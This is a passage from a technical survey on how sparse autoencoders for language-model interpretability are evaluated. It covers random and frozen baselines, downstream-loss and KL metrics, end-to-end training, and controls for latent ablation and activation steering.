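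Korznikov and colleagues also measured how the network's predictions change when reconstructions replace its activations. They used the cross-entropy loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each next token $v$ with the original and the reconstructed activations. The KL divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than trained SAEs on both measures. The soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them, but ReLU SAEs are a lenient baseline because they reconstruct activations less well than fully trained BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

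### Noise and statistical significance

Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance, and the word "match" describes the results poorly. They made 30 comparisons per measure, covering five frozen variants, two architectures and three sites. The trained SAE differs significantly from the baseline in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing.

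They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. With three runs on each side,

$$t = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{b}}{\sqrt{(s_a^2 + s_b^2)/3}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages and $s_a$ and $s_b$ the standard deviations. For explained variance, the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder give

$$t = \frac{0.852 - 0.785}{\sqrt{(0.001^2 + 0.001^2)/3}} \approx 82.$$

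For probing with one latent, the trained SAE and its closest baseline, the covariance-matched frozen decoder, give

$$t = \frac{0.721 - 0.692}{\sqrt{(0.026^2 + 0.014^2)/3}} \approx 1.7.$$

The second $t$ value would have to exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the trained SAE's favor. The probing gap is a little under half the explained-variance gap, but its standard error is about 20 times as large. If probing were as precise as explained variance, the same gap would give a $t$ of about 36. With five runs on each side instead of three, the difference would be significant at the same averages and standard deviations.

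A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence of a match. The 95% confidence interval for this probing gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.08, which is wide given that the trained SAE scores only 0.22 above chance. For editing, the trained SAE could be anywhere from about 0.11 worse than the soft-frozen decoder to 0.09 better.

The printed averages and standard deviations reproduce the counts of 21 and 20 if the tests are one-sided, but two-sided tests would leave about 15 significant comparisons on each measure. At least one comparison also involves an SAE that failed to train, which any trained SAE would be expected to beat. This SAE, the covariance-matched frozen decoder for JumpReLU on Llama, explains none of the variance and has a probing score of exactly 0.5.

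Most of the significant differences come from the two stricter baselines. By the same calculation, trained SAEs differ significantly from the soft-frozen decoder in all six comparisons on explained variance, two on probing and none on editing. The claim that baselines match trained SAEs therefore rests mainly on the soft-frozen decoder, and its strength depends on how random that decoder is.

### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

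Korznikov and colleagues designed this baseline to test what they call the lazy-training hypothesis. In lazy training, a network's loss falls sharply while its weights barely move. They saw a similar pattern in a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random initial values. They concluded that an SAE might get most of its performance from small adjustments to a random dictionary, without finding new directions.

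They support this with a geometric argument. Suppose the network has a feature with direction $\mathbf{f}$. A soft-frozen decoder can represent it exactly only if one of its $m$ random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$ with $\mathbf{f}$. In $n$ dimensions, the probability of that is at most

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2}.$$

With $n = 2304$, $m = 73{,}728$ and $\tau = 0.8$, this is less than $10^{-315}$. A soft-frozen dictionary will almost certainly not contain a given feature's exact direction, so Korznikov and colleagues attribute its good scores to efficient combinations of nearly fixed random directions.

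The argument rules out an exact match, but a partial match can still be substantial. A simple calculation, which Korznikov and colleagues don't make, shows how substantial. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be a random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ a learned direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The decoder direction

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

also has length 1, and its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{w}$ is 0.8, as the constraint requires. Its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{u}$ is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. By the same bound as before, the probability that any of the 73,728 random directions reaches 0.6 with a given feature is below $10^{-175}$. A soft-frozen direction can therefore carry a learned component that a random dictionary would never have by chance.

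A stricter limit than 0.80 would leave less room for learning, as the same calculation shows:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest rotation | Possible cosine with a learned direction | Multiple of the chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 15 |

Good scores at 0.95 would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis than good scores at 0.80, but they still wouldn't come from a random dictionary.

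The results for the uniform frozen decoder suggest that the soft-frozen decoder does use this room. Much of the frozen decoder's explained variance needs no learning at all. For any given activation, the 160 best-aligned of 73,728 random directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.066 with it. Adding them up gives a component of $160 \times 0.066 \approx 10.5$ along the activation. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about $\sqrt{160} \approx 12.6$. The sum, suitably scaled, therefore explains

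$$\frac{10.5^2}{10.5^2 + 12.6^2} \approx 0.41$$

of the activation's variation. The frozen decoder achieved 0.430.

The soft-frozen decoder also starts from uniform random directions. The only difference is that they can rotate by up to 37 degrees. This raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, 84% of the way to the fully trained SAE, and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.728. The baseline's best results are therefore evidence of learning in the decoder. The score for probing with one latent barely changes, from 0.669 to 0.659, as one might expect, since probing doesn't use the decoder directions.

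The evidence that SAEs train lazily is also limited to the start of training. In the JumpReLU SAE, the cosine similarities had fallen from near 1 to around 0.8 between 5% and 10% of the way through. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) independently trained a free and a soft-frozen SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The median cosine similarity between the decoder's final directions and their starting points was 0.231 in the free SAE and 0.800 in the soft-frozen one, so about half or more of the soft-frozen directions had moved as far as the constraint allowed. Noël used TopK SAEs and only 12 million training tokens, so the comparison with Korznikov and colleagues isn't exact. But if directions move this far over so few tokens, they are unlikely to stay near their starts over 500 million.

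The hypothesis may still hold in a weaker form. An SAE can evidently reach most of its final explained variance before most of its directions have moved far, which is a good reason not to treat explained variance as a sign that the directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues found in a synthetic experiment with known features that SAEs could reconstruct well while missing most of the true directions.

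### What the controls leave trained

All three baselines receive activations from a trained network, so their good scores could reflect what the network learned as easily as the text or the architecture. Separating these explanations requires a randomized network, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't include.

Shi and colleagues also note that the SAE's biases, thresholds and whichever half is not frozen still learn. In their view, the baselines therefore limit what can be concluded from a high score about the learned directions, but do not show that dictionary learning is ineffective in general. They also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which a decoder frozen at its random start did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. The test used the small language model GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and checked whether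 editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of inserting an activation from a different prompt. The mask in RAVEL may be more forgiving than this limit on edits, because it can choose freely among all the latents active on either city, which could be around 320 at an L0 of 160.

Vision models give similarly mixed results. Korznikov and colleagues showed example images for latents of trained and wholly random SAEs side by side, using CLIP, a model that links images and text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds scores for the same kind of comparison, using images of birds and everyday scenes that people had labeled with concepts. CKNNA, a similarity measure, was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Only TAPAScore and scores based on matching latents to the labeled concepts clearly separated trained SAEs from both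 an untrained SAE and random activations.

Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. In the first version, of February 2026, they concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and a summary posted with the paper called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In their ICML 2026 abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results support this second claim better, because a researcher who saw only an editing score of 0.73 or an explanation score of 0.88 could not tell whether the decoder had been free to learn its directions.

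### A protocol for new SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who cites standard metrics as evidence that a new kind of SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Use covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that is part of the argument.
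3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

The fourth step matters because the metrics can give different results even within one experiment. At layer 12, probing with one latent doesn't separate the trained BatchTopK SAE from its best baseline, but probing with five gives 0.849 for the SAE and 0.797 for the baseline. The gap is also larger with five latents at the other sites, where the best baseline trails by 3.0% to 7.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think trained latents complement one another better, even where the best single latent is no more accurate.

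For the third step, three seeds are few for measures as noisy as probing and editing. Seeds also capture only part of the uncertainty, because a single comparison between a trained SAE and a baseline depends on choices such as learning rate and sparsity. Noël recommends reporting the range across those choices too. The extra compute is moderate for models of this size. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor per SAE, so three baselines with three seeds each add about 108 hours for one layer.

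## Downstream loss when reconstructions replace activations

Explained variance counts every part of a reconstruction error equally, but a network's later layers may ignore some parts of an activation and depend heavily on others. Researchers therefore also pass an SAE's reconstructions to the later layers and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. The result depends on the learned weights of those layers, which ordinary SAE training doesn't use, so downstream loss is a natural candidate for telling learned structure from induced features. In its usual form, however, it cannot be used to compare a trained network with a randomized one.

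### Loss recovered

The usual calculation, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out, takes three runs of the network over the same text:

1. Run the network unchanged and record its next-token loss, $L_{\text{base}}$.
2. Run it again, but replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The later layers compute from these, and the loss is $L_{\text{SAE}}$.
3. Run it a third time with zeros in place of the activations, which gives $L_{\text{zero}}$.

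$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 1 means the network predicts as well as it did with the original activations, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros. Heap and colleagues describe the complement of this ratio in words, but they also treat a higher score as better.

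In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the unchanged network, 3.2 with reconstructions and 11.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then $(11.0 - 3.2)/(11.0 - 3.0) = 0.975$.

A loss recovered score can look nearly perfect mostly because the baseline it is measured against is so poor. If every position in the residual stream holds the same vector, the later layers receive no information about the text and can at best predict each token at its overall frequency. Replacing the activations with zeros usually gives an even higher loss. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report this compute equivalent.

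Another option is to replace the activations with their average. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues for this because zeros lie far from anything the later layers normally receive, which inflates the apparent damage. The average is a stricter reference. If it gives a loss of 8.0 in the invented example, the scores change as follows:

| SAE | Loss with reconstructions | Score against zeros | Score against the average |
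|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.2 | 0.975 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 4.0 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

The reference also depends on where the SAE sits. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the network has computed so far, while zeroing the output of one attention layer might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1. An attention SAE that adds 0.02 to the loss would score 0.80, below a residual-stream SAE that adds 0.2. Scores from different sites are therefore not comparable, and some researchers drop the reference and report the plain increase in loss or, as in *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), divide that increase by the original loss.

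### The KL variant

Cross-entropy loss uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the network gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and using the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the loss stays the same even though the other two probabilities have swapped. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities detects the swap, with a value of $0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.42$.

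The benchmark suite SAEBench includes a normalized version, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes as

$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{SAE}})}{\text{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{zero}})},$$

where each $P$ is the network's output distribution in one of the three runs. The target is the network's own prediction, so a reconstruction can never do better than the original, whereas a lucky error can lower the cross-entropy loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that KL needs less text for a precise estimate, especially where many next tokens are plausible.

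### Why the ratio fails on a randomized network

A simple model shows why loss recovered, as Heap and colleagues put it, "only makes sense for the trained variant".

A transformer gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a random network's scores are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, unrelated to the right answer. Its expected loss is then approximately

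$$L_{\text{base}} \approx \ln V + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The smaller Pythia models have 50,304 output scores, so $\ln V$ is 10.826. Before training, the loss is close to this value if the scores are small, and higher if they are large, because the network then assigns high probability to arbitrary tokens. If the bias terms are zero, as they usually are at this stage, replacing the residual stream with zeros makes every score zero and the loss exactly $\ln V$. Deleting the activations therefore slightly lowers the loss, and the denominator of the ratio is about $-\sigma^2/2$.

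With $\sigma = 0.2$ the denominator is about −0.02, and chance differences in the scores of common tokens can easily be as large. These numbers are invented, apart from the value of $\ln V$:

| Network | $L_{\text{base}}$ | $L_{\text{SAE}}$ | $L_{\text{zero}}$ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3.000 | 3.200 | 11.000 | 0.975 |
| Random, $\sigma = 0.2$, first draw of weights | 10.846 | 10.841 | 10.826 | 0.75 |
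| Random, $\sigma = 0.2$, second draw | 10.836 | 10.846 | 10.826 | 2.0 |
| Random, $\sigma = 0.2$, third draw | 10.825 | 10.830 | 10.826 | −4.0 |
| Random, $\sigma = 2$ | 12.826 | 12.626 | 10.826 | 0.90 |

In the three small-scale draws, the reconstruction changes the loss by at most 0.01 nats, yet the score ranges from −4 to 2. The last row is more misleading because larger random weights give a stable score of 0.90, which looks good but means that the reconstruction has preserved 90% of the network's *excess* loss over an even guess. Using the average activation as the reference doesn't help. A random network that receives the average at every position makes the same arbitrary guess everywhere, which is about as bad as its usual guesses, so the denominator is close to zero at any $\sigma$.

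### KL against the random network's own output

KL avoids this problem because its target is whatever the network would have output, sensible or not. In the same model, the divergence between the random network's output and an even guess is about $\sigma^2/2$, which is always positive. If the scores with and without the reconstruction have correlation $\rho$ and the same spread, then

$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{SAE}}) \approx (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{KL score} \approx 1 - \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/2} = 2\rho - 1.$$

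The scale of the weights cancels in the KL score, so the score is well defined for a random network. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$, the score is 0.90. The raw divergence depends on scale. At the same correlation, it is 0.002 nats for $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.2 nats for $\sigma = 2$.

But for a random network, the repaired KL score is another measure of reconstruction quality, taken after the remaining layers. A random output matrix roughly preserves angles, so $\rho$ approximately equals the cosine similarity between the network's final vectors with and without the reconstruction. SAEs often reconstruct the activations of randomized networks well, so these networks could also have high KL scores.

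A gap in favor of the trained network would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the SAE keeps what the trained layers use or just that the trained network's activations are easier to reconstruct. Comparing SAEs with equal explained variance would help distinguish these possibilities. Even then, the comparison would measure how much the SAE's errors disrupt the later layers, not which latents reflect learning.

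### What downstream loss does detect

On a single trained network, loss recovered detects failures that explanation scores can miss. It showed that the very small SAEs Heap and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B were poor, even though their explanation scores looked normal. It was also clearly lower for the SAEs they trained on only a million tokens, although explanation scores for those SAEs dropped only slightly in the earliest layers.

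*VASAE* (2026) includes a control dictionary whose decoder directions are fixed at the network's own token vectors, with one latent for each token in the vocabulary. This dictionary did much worse on reconstruction measures than a standard SAE of the same size. In the networks tested, then, token vectors alone are not enough to rebuild the residual stream, even though latents for single tokens can get excellent explanation scores. However, the control does not show that the standard SAE's extra directions are features. The soft-frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on downstream loss.

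Loss recovered is a single number for a whole dictionary, and frequent features dominate it. Suppose an SAE misses a feature active on one token in 100,000, and each miss raises the loss on that token by 3 nats. The average loss rises by 0.00003 nats, and with the invented reference of 11.0 the score falls by about 0.000004. Missing a feature active on one token in ten, where each miss adds only 0.05 nats, lowers the score by 0.0006, over 150 times as much. A dictionary could therefore lack every rare feature that a researcher cares about and still score very well, and a good score does not validate any particular latent.

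### Errors of equal size, unequal effects

Two reconstructions can be equally accurate and still affect the output differently. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this in a two-dimensional case where the activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE reconstructs the first as $(0.5, 0)$ and the second perfectly, while another reconstructs the first perfectly and the second as $(0, 0.5)$. Both use one latent per activation and have the same total squared error. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, only the first SAE's error can change the output.

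Squared error and downstream loss are often closely related. Gao and colleagues found that downstream loss follows a power law in squared error when sparsity is fixed and only the size of the SAE varies. At the same squared error, however, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions. In their experiments, changing $k$ after training could also break the relation. Where the SAE is placed seems to matter too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the open model Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and on feedforward layers tended to preserve predictions better than SAEs on attention outputs.

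In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the network's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called the errors pathological because SAEs seemed to fail in the directions that mattered most.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to the use of random directions as the baseline. The network is less sensitive to random perturbations because they are spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A more realistic perturbation follows the difference between two activations from unrelated text, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They reran the experiment on about 2 million tokens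 with both kinds of realistic perturbation. Reconstructions again did far more damage than evenly spread noise, but generally about as much as the realistic perturbations. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs across a range of sparsity levels. Other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

SAE errors are probably no worse than other errors of the same size in directions that the network uses, but they are not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found a small systematic effect. Gradually moving a real activation toward another barely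 changes the output at first, then changes it abruptly. Moving it toward the other activation's reconstruction gives nearly the same curve, with a slightly weaker response.

When a random control uses noise of the same size as the SAE's error, the noise's covariance can decide the outcome, much as the choice between uniform and covariance-matched directions did for frozen decoders.

### Training SAEs on their downstream effect

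An ordinary SAE may spend much of its capacity on patterns in the text that the network hardly uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to prevent this by training on the output directly. Their end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the network, whose weights stay fixed, and minimizes

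$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ are the output probabilities with original and reconstructed activations, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss asks the reconstruction to resemble the activation. A second version adds a penalty on squared differences between the two runs' activations at all later layers.

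These are results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where each SAE started with 46,080 latents. The unchanged network has a loss of 3.139.

| SAE | L0 | Latents still in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary, sparser | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end, sparser | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer penalty | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

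At the same L0, both end-to-end versions increased loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more latents or twice the data didn't noticeably narrow the gap in loss. At similar L0, Braun and colleagues found no difference in explanation scores between ordinary SAEs and the end-to-end version with the later-layer penalty.

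With the plain end-to-end SAE inserted, activations at every later layer differed much more from the originals than with the ordinary SAE, so the network computed a similar output in a different way. Two training runs from different random starts also produced quite different directions. Many dictionaries can evidently produce the same output, so a low downstream loss does not identify the one that corresponds to the network's own computation. The later-layer penalty largely fixed both the difference in activations and the inconsistency between runs.

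Braun and colleagues consider the objection that a measure loses its value once it becomes a training target. They reply that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so one should optimize for that. This is a reasonable defense of the training method, but downstream loss is still not independent evidence, because end-to-end SAEs are designed to make it low.

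Later tests on other measures have been less favorable to end-to-end SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim added latents' decoder directions to activations on text where the latents were inactive. At an L0 of around 30, the directions of plain end-to-end SAEs changed the output least, even though those SAEs had trained only on the output and sparsity. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the directions are spread too evenly over the space. They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the network's performance at a given L0.

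Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage of training can provide most of the benefit of end-to-end training. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which closed 20% to 50% of the remaining gap in cross-entropy. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, this took about half as long as training on both losses throughout. It matched or beat that method for TopK SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

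The SAEs trained on both losses throughout had cross-entropy scores similar to the briefly tuned ones but did notably worse on several other tests, including RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. Karvonen suggests that correlated training examples may be to blame, since end-to-end training has to process text in order and cannot shuffle activations. It is also possible that these SAEs are more faithful to the network and that current tests undervalue them. Brief tuning improved sparse probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered their scores on removing spurious correlations. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and inconsistent.

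A further experiment by Karvonen shows that a dictionary may need only a small change to improve its downstream loss. Restricting the tuning to a rank-2 correction of the SAE's weights, which can shift all the latents along only two shared directions per matrix, still gave more than half of the full gain. Small adapters placed after the SAE gave about 60%, and combining them with full tuning added almost nothing. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and adjusts the language model instead. Karvonen describes its gains as similar to those of end-to-end training, although the latents keep the same encoder and write the same directions.

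## Ablating features and steering with them

Downstream loss is a metric for a whole dictionary. To test whether a single latent matters, researchers delete its contribution or push the activations along its direction, then measure how the network's output changes. Like downstream loss, the result depends on the weights of the later layers, so it could in principle separate features that the network uses from features that an SAE would find anyway. But almost any change to an activation changes the output, so the evidence is how much larger the latent's effect is than that of a matched control.

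### The two operations

Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the activation at token $t$, and $z_{t,j}$ the activation of latent $j$ there. Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t - z_{t,j}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Everything else in the activation stays, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Mean ablation, a common variant, sets the latent to its average value instead of zero. Steering adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $\mathbf{d}$, whether or not any latent is active:

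$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

The direction can be a latent's decoder direction or come from outside the SAE, for example from the average difference between activations on two sets of examples.

Researchers then measure the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the intervention, the change in one token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), the score on a task, or a language model's rating of the generated text. The choice of measure matters because increases and decreases can cancel out, so an average of signed changes can be close to zero even if most ablations have a sizable effect. In 46% of the ablations that Noël measured, removing a latent *raised* the probability of the network's original top prediction.

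### Why an effect alone proves little

For a small edit $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \mathbf{G}\,\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at that activation. There is no linear term, because the divergence is zero without an edit and can only rise from there. A randomized network has a matrix $\mathbf{G}$ too, so deleting a latent changes its output as well.

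The formula also implies that doubling the length of an edit quadruples the divergence, so a strongly active latent can look important just because deleting it makes a large edit. Noël shows that this can reverse a comparison. On Gemma-2-2B, the median edit had a length of 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. Measured by raw KL, the rarest latents of a trained SAE had 0.68 times the effect of equally rare latents in an untrained random dictionary. After dividing each KL by the length of its edit, they had 1.69 times the effect. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same latents and control.

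Dividing by length may not fully correct for the size of an edit. Suppose the network is equally sensitive to two latents' directions, with $\text{KL} = 0.005 \times \text{length}^2$, and the edits have lengths 2 and 8. The divergences are 0.02 and 0.32, or 0.01 and 0.04 per unit of length, so the larger edit still looks four times as important. Comparing each latent with a control edit of the same length avoids having to choose a correction.

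### Random directions and other decoder directions

The least strict useful control is a random direction of equal length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, where they tried to stop language models from revealing personal information memorized in training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. Testing these four kinds of information with SAEs at three depths in each model gave 36 cases. For each case, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct information, then tested it on 50 other patients and nine prompt formats.

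Their intervention subtracts $2z_{t,j}\mathbf{d}_j$, twice as much as ablation does. The control replaces $\mathbf{d}_j$ with a random direction but keeps the length of the edit at every token. A case passed their full test if all of these held:

- The average log-probability of the correct tokens fell by at least 0.3.
- The sum of $\log_2(\text{rank})$ over those tokens rose by at least 1, where a token's rank is its place in the model's ordering of candidates.
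- Both changes were at least five times as large as under the control.

Of the 36 cases, 17 met the log-probability criterion, but only one passed the full test. In 8 of those 17, the random direction suppressed the information more than the chosen latent did, according to the printed averages.

As with the evenly spread noise once used to judge SAE errors, a network may react unusually to a random direction because real activations hardly vary along it. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control on four of the cases, all involving names. They replaced the chosen latent's direction with those of 20 other latents from the same SAE, again at equal length and at the same tokens. The middle columns give changes in log-probability:

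| Case | Chosen latent | Random direction | Other decoder directions, mean ± SD | Others stronger than chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 ± 0.014 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 ± 0.30 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 ± 3.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 ± 6.38 | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen latent had more than twice the effect of a random direction, but most other latents' directions would have worked even better. In all four cases, the decoder directions had a larger average effect than the random ones, so a latent can have a larger effect than random directions merely by being in a dictionary.

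Only the Llama layer 16 latent passed the test. Suppressing it changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one point, while the Qwen and Gemma interventions lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points. The Qwen and Gemma interventions probably reduced the log-probability of the names by damaging the models in general.

In a second study, Lee and colleagues chose latents by how often they were active just before the personal information, without looking at log-probabilities. They report that 146 of 150 latents were indistinguishable from a random direction, but the criterion was loose. They measured how much higher the log-probability of the correct information was for a text that contained it than for the same text with a different value in its place. Then they ablated a latent and computed how much of that advantage remained. A latent counted as indistinguishable if the remainder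 was between half and twice the remainder under the random-direction control. For emails in Llama, the advantage was 3.560 nats, of which 3.559 remained under the control, so a latent could have removed 1.5 nats, over 40% of the advantage, and still counted as indistinguishable.

### Matched latents and matched disruption

The decoder-direction control applies other latents' directions at tokens where those latents may not be active. A more closely matched control ablates other latents at tokens where they are active, using latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones under test.

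McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday topics while steering it toward something unrelated, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Sometimes the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and Llama started over and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Without steering, it never started over in 7,892 trials.

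McKenzie and colleagues looked for latents involved in these restarts by comparing activations on matching question-answer pairs with activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26 that differed. Setting these latents to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random latents matched for frequency and magnitude gave a rate of 4.2%. The score of the first attempt hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4, so the ablation did not simply make the model worse.

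The drop of one percentage point is about 2.8 standard errors if the responses are independent. The responses come from only 38 prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger, but ablating the 26 latents also reduced the rate by 30% to 45% on 20 new prompts. The result supports a causal role for the group. It is weaker evidence of what the latents represent, since roughly half were more active on off-topic text and the other half on on-topic text.

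The strictest control equalizes disruption instead of the size of the edit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. The directions were average differences between activations on answers that showed a behavior and answers that didn't, so they came from labeled examples and not from an SAE. Raj chose a layer and strength for each on one set of questions, limited the permitted loss of accuracy on three benchmarks, and then froze the settings. This left 109 different interventions to compare with three controls:

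- *Equal length.* Twenty random directions with the same length as the real one.
- *Shuffled labels.* Twenty directions computed from the same examples, after swapping the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half. These directions come from real activation differences but no longer track the behavior.
- *Equal disruption.* Random directions scaled until they changed next-token predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviors as much as the real direction did, to within 10%.

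On new two-choice questions, the real directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. All three controls produced shifts near zero. If a direction passes the last control, its effect is specific to its target, because it causes no more general disruption than the control does.

Even this doesn't guarantee the same effect in other settings. In free-form text, judged flattery rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems outside the protected benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average.

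These controls rule out different alternatives, and a latent that passes one can fail the next:

| Control | What it equalizes | What could still explain a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | length of the edit | later layers react more to any direction that real activations use |
| Other decoder direction | length, and membership in the dictionary | the chosen latent normally fires at these tokens and the other doesn't |
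| Latents matched for frequency and magnitude | how often and how strongly they fire | the chosen latents disrupt the output more in general |
| Equal disruption on other prompts | general effect on predictions | little besides an effect specific to the target |

### The choice of token

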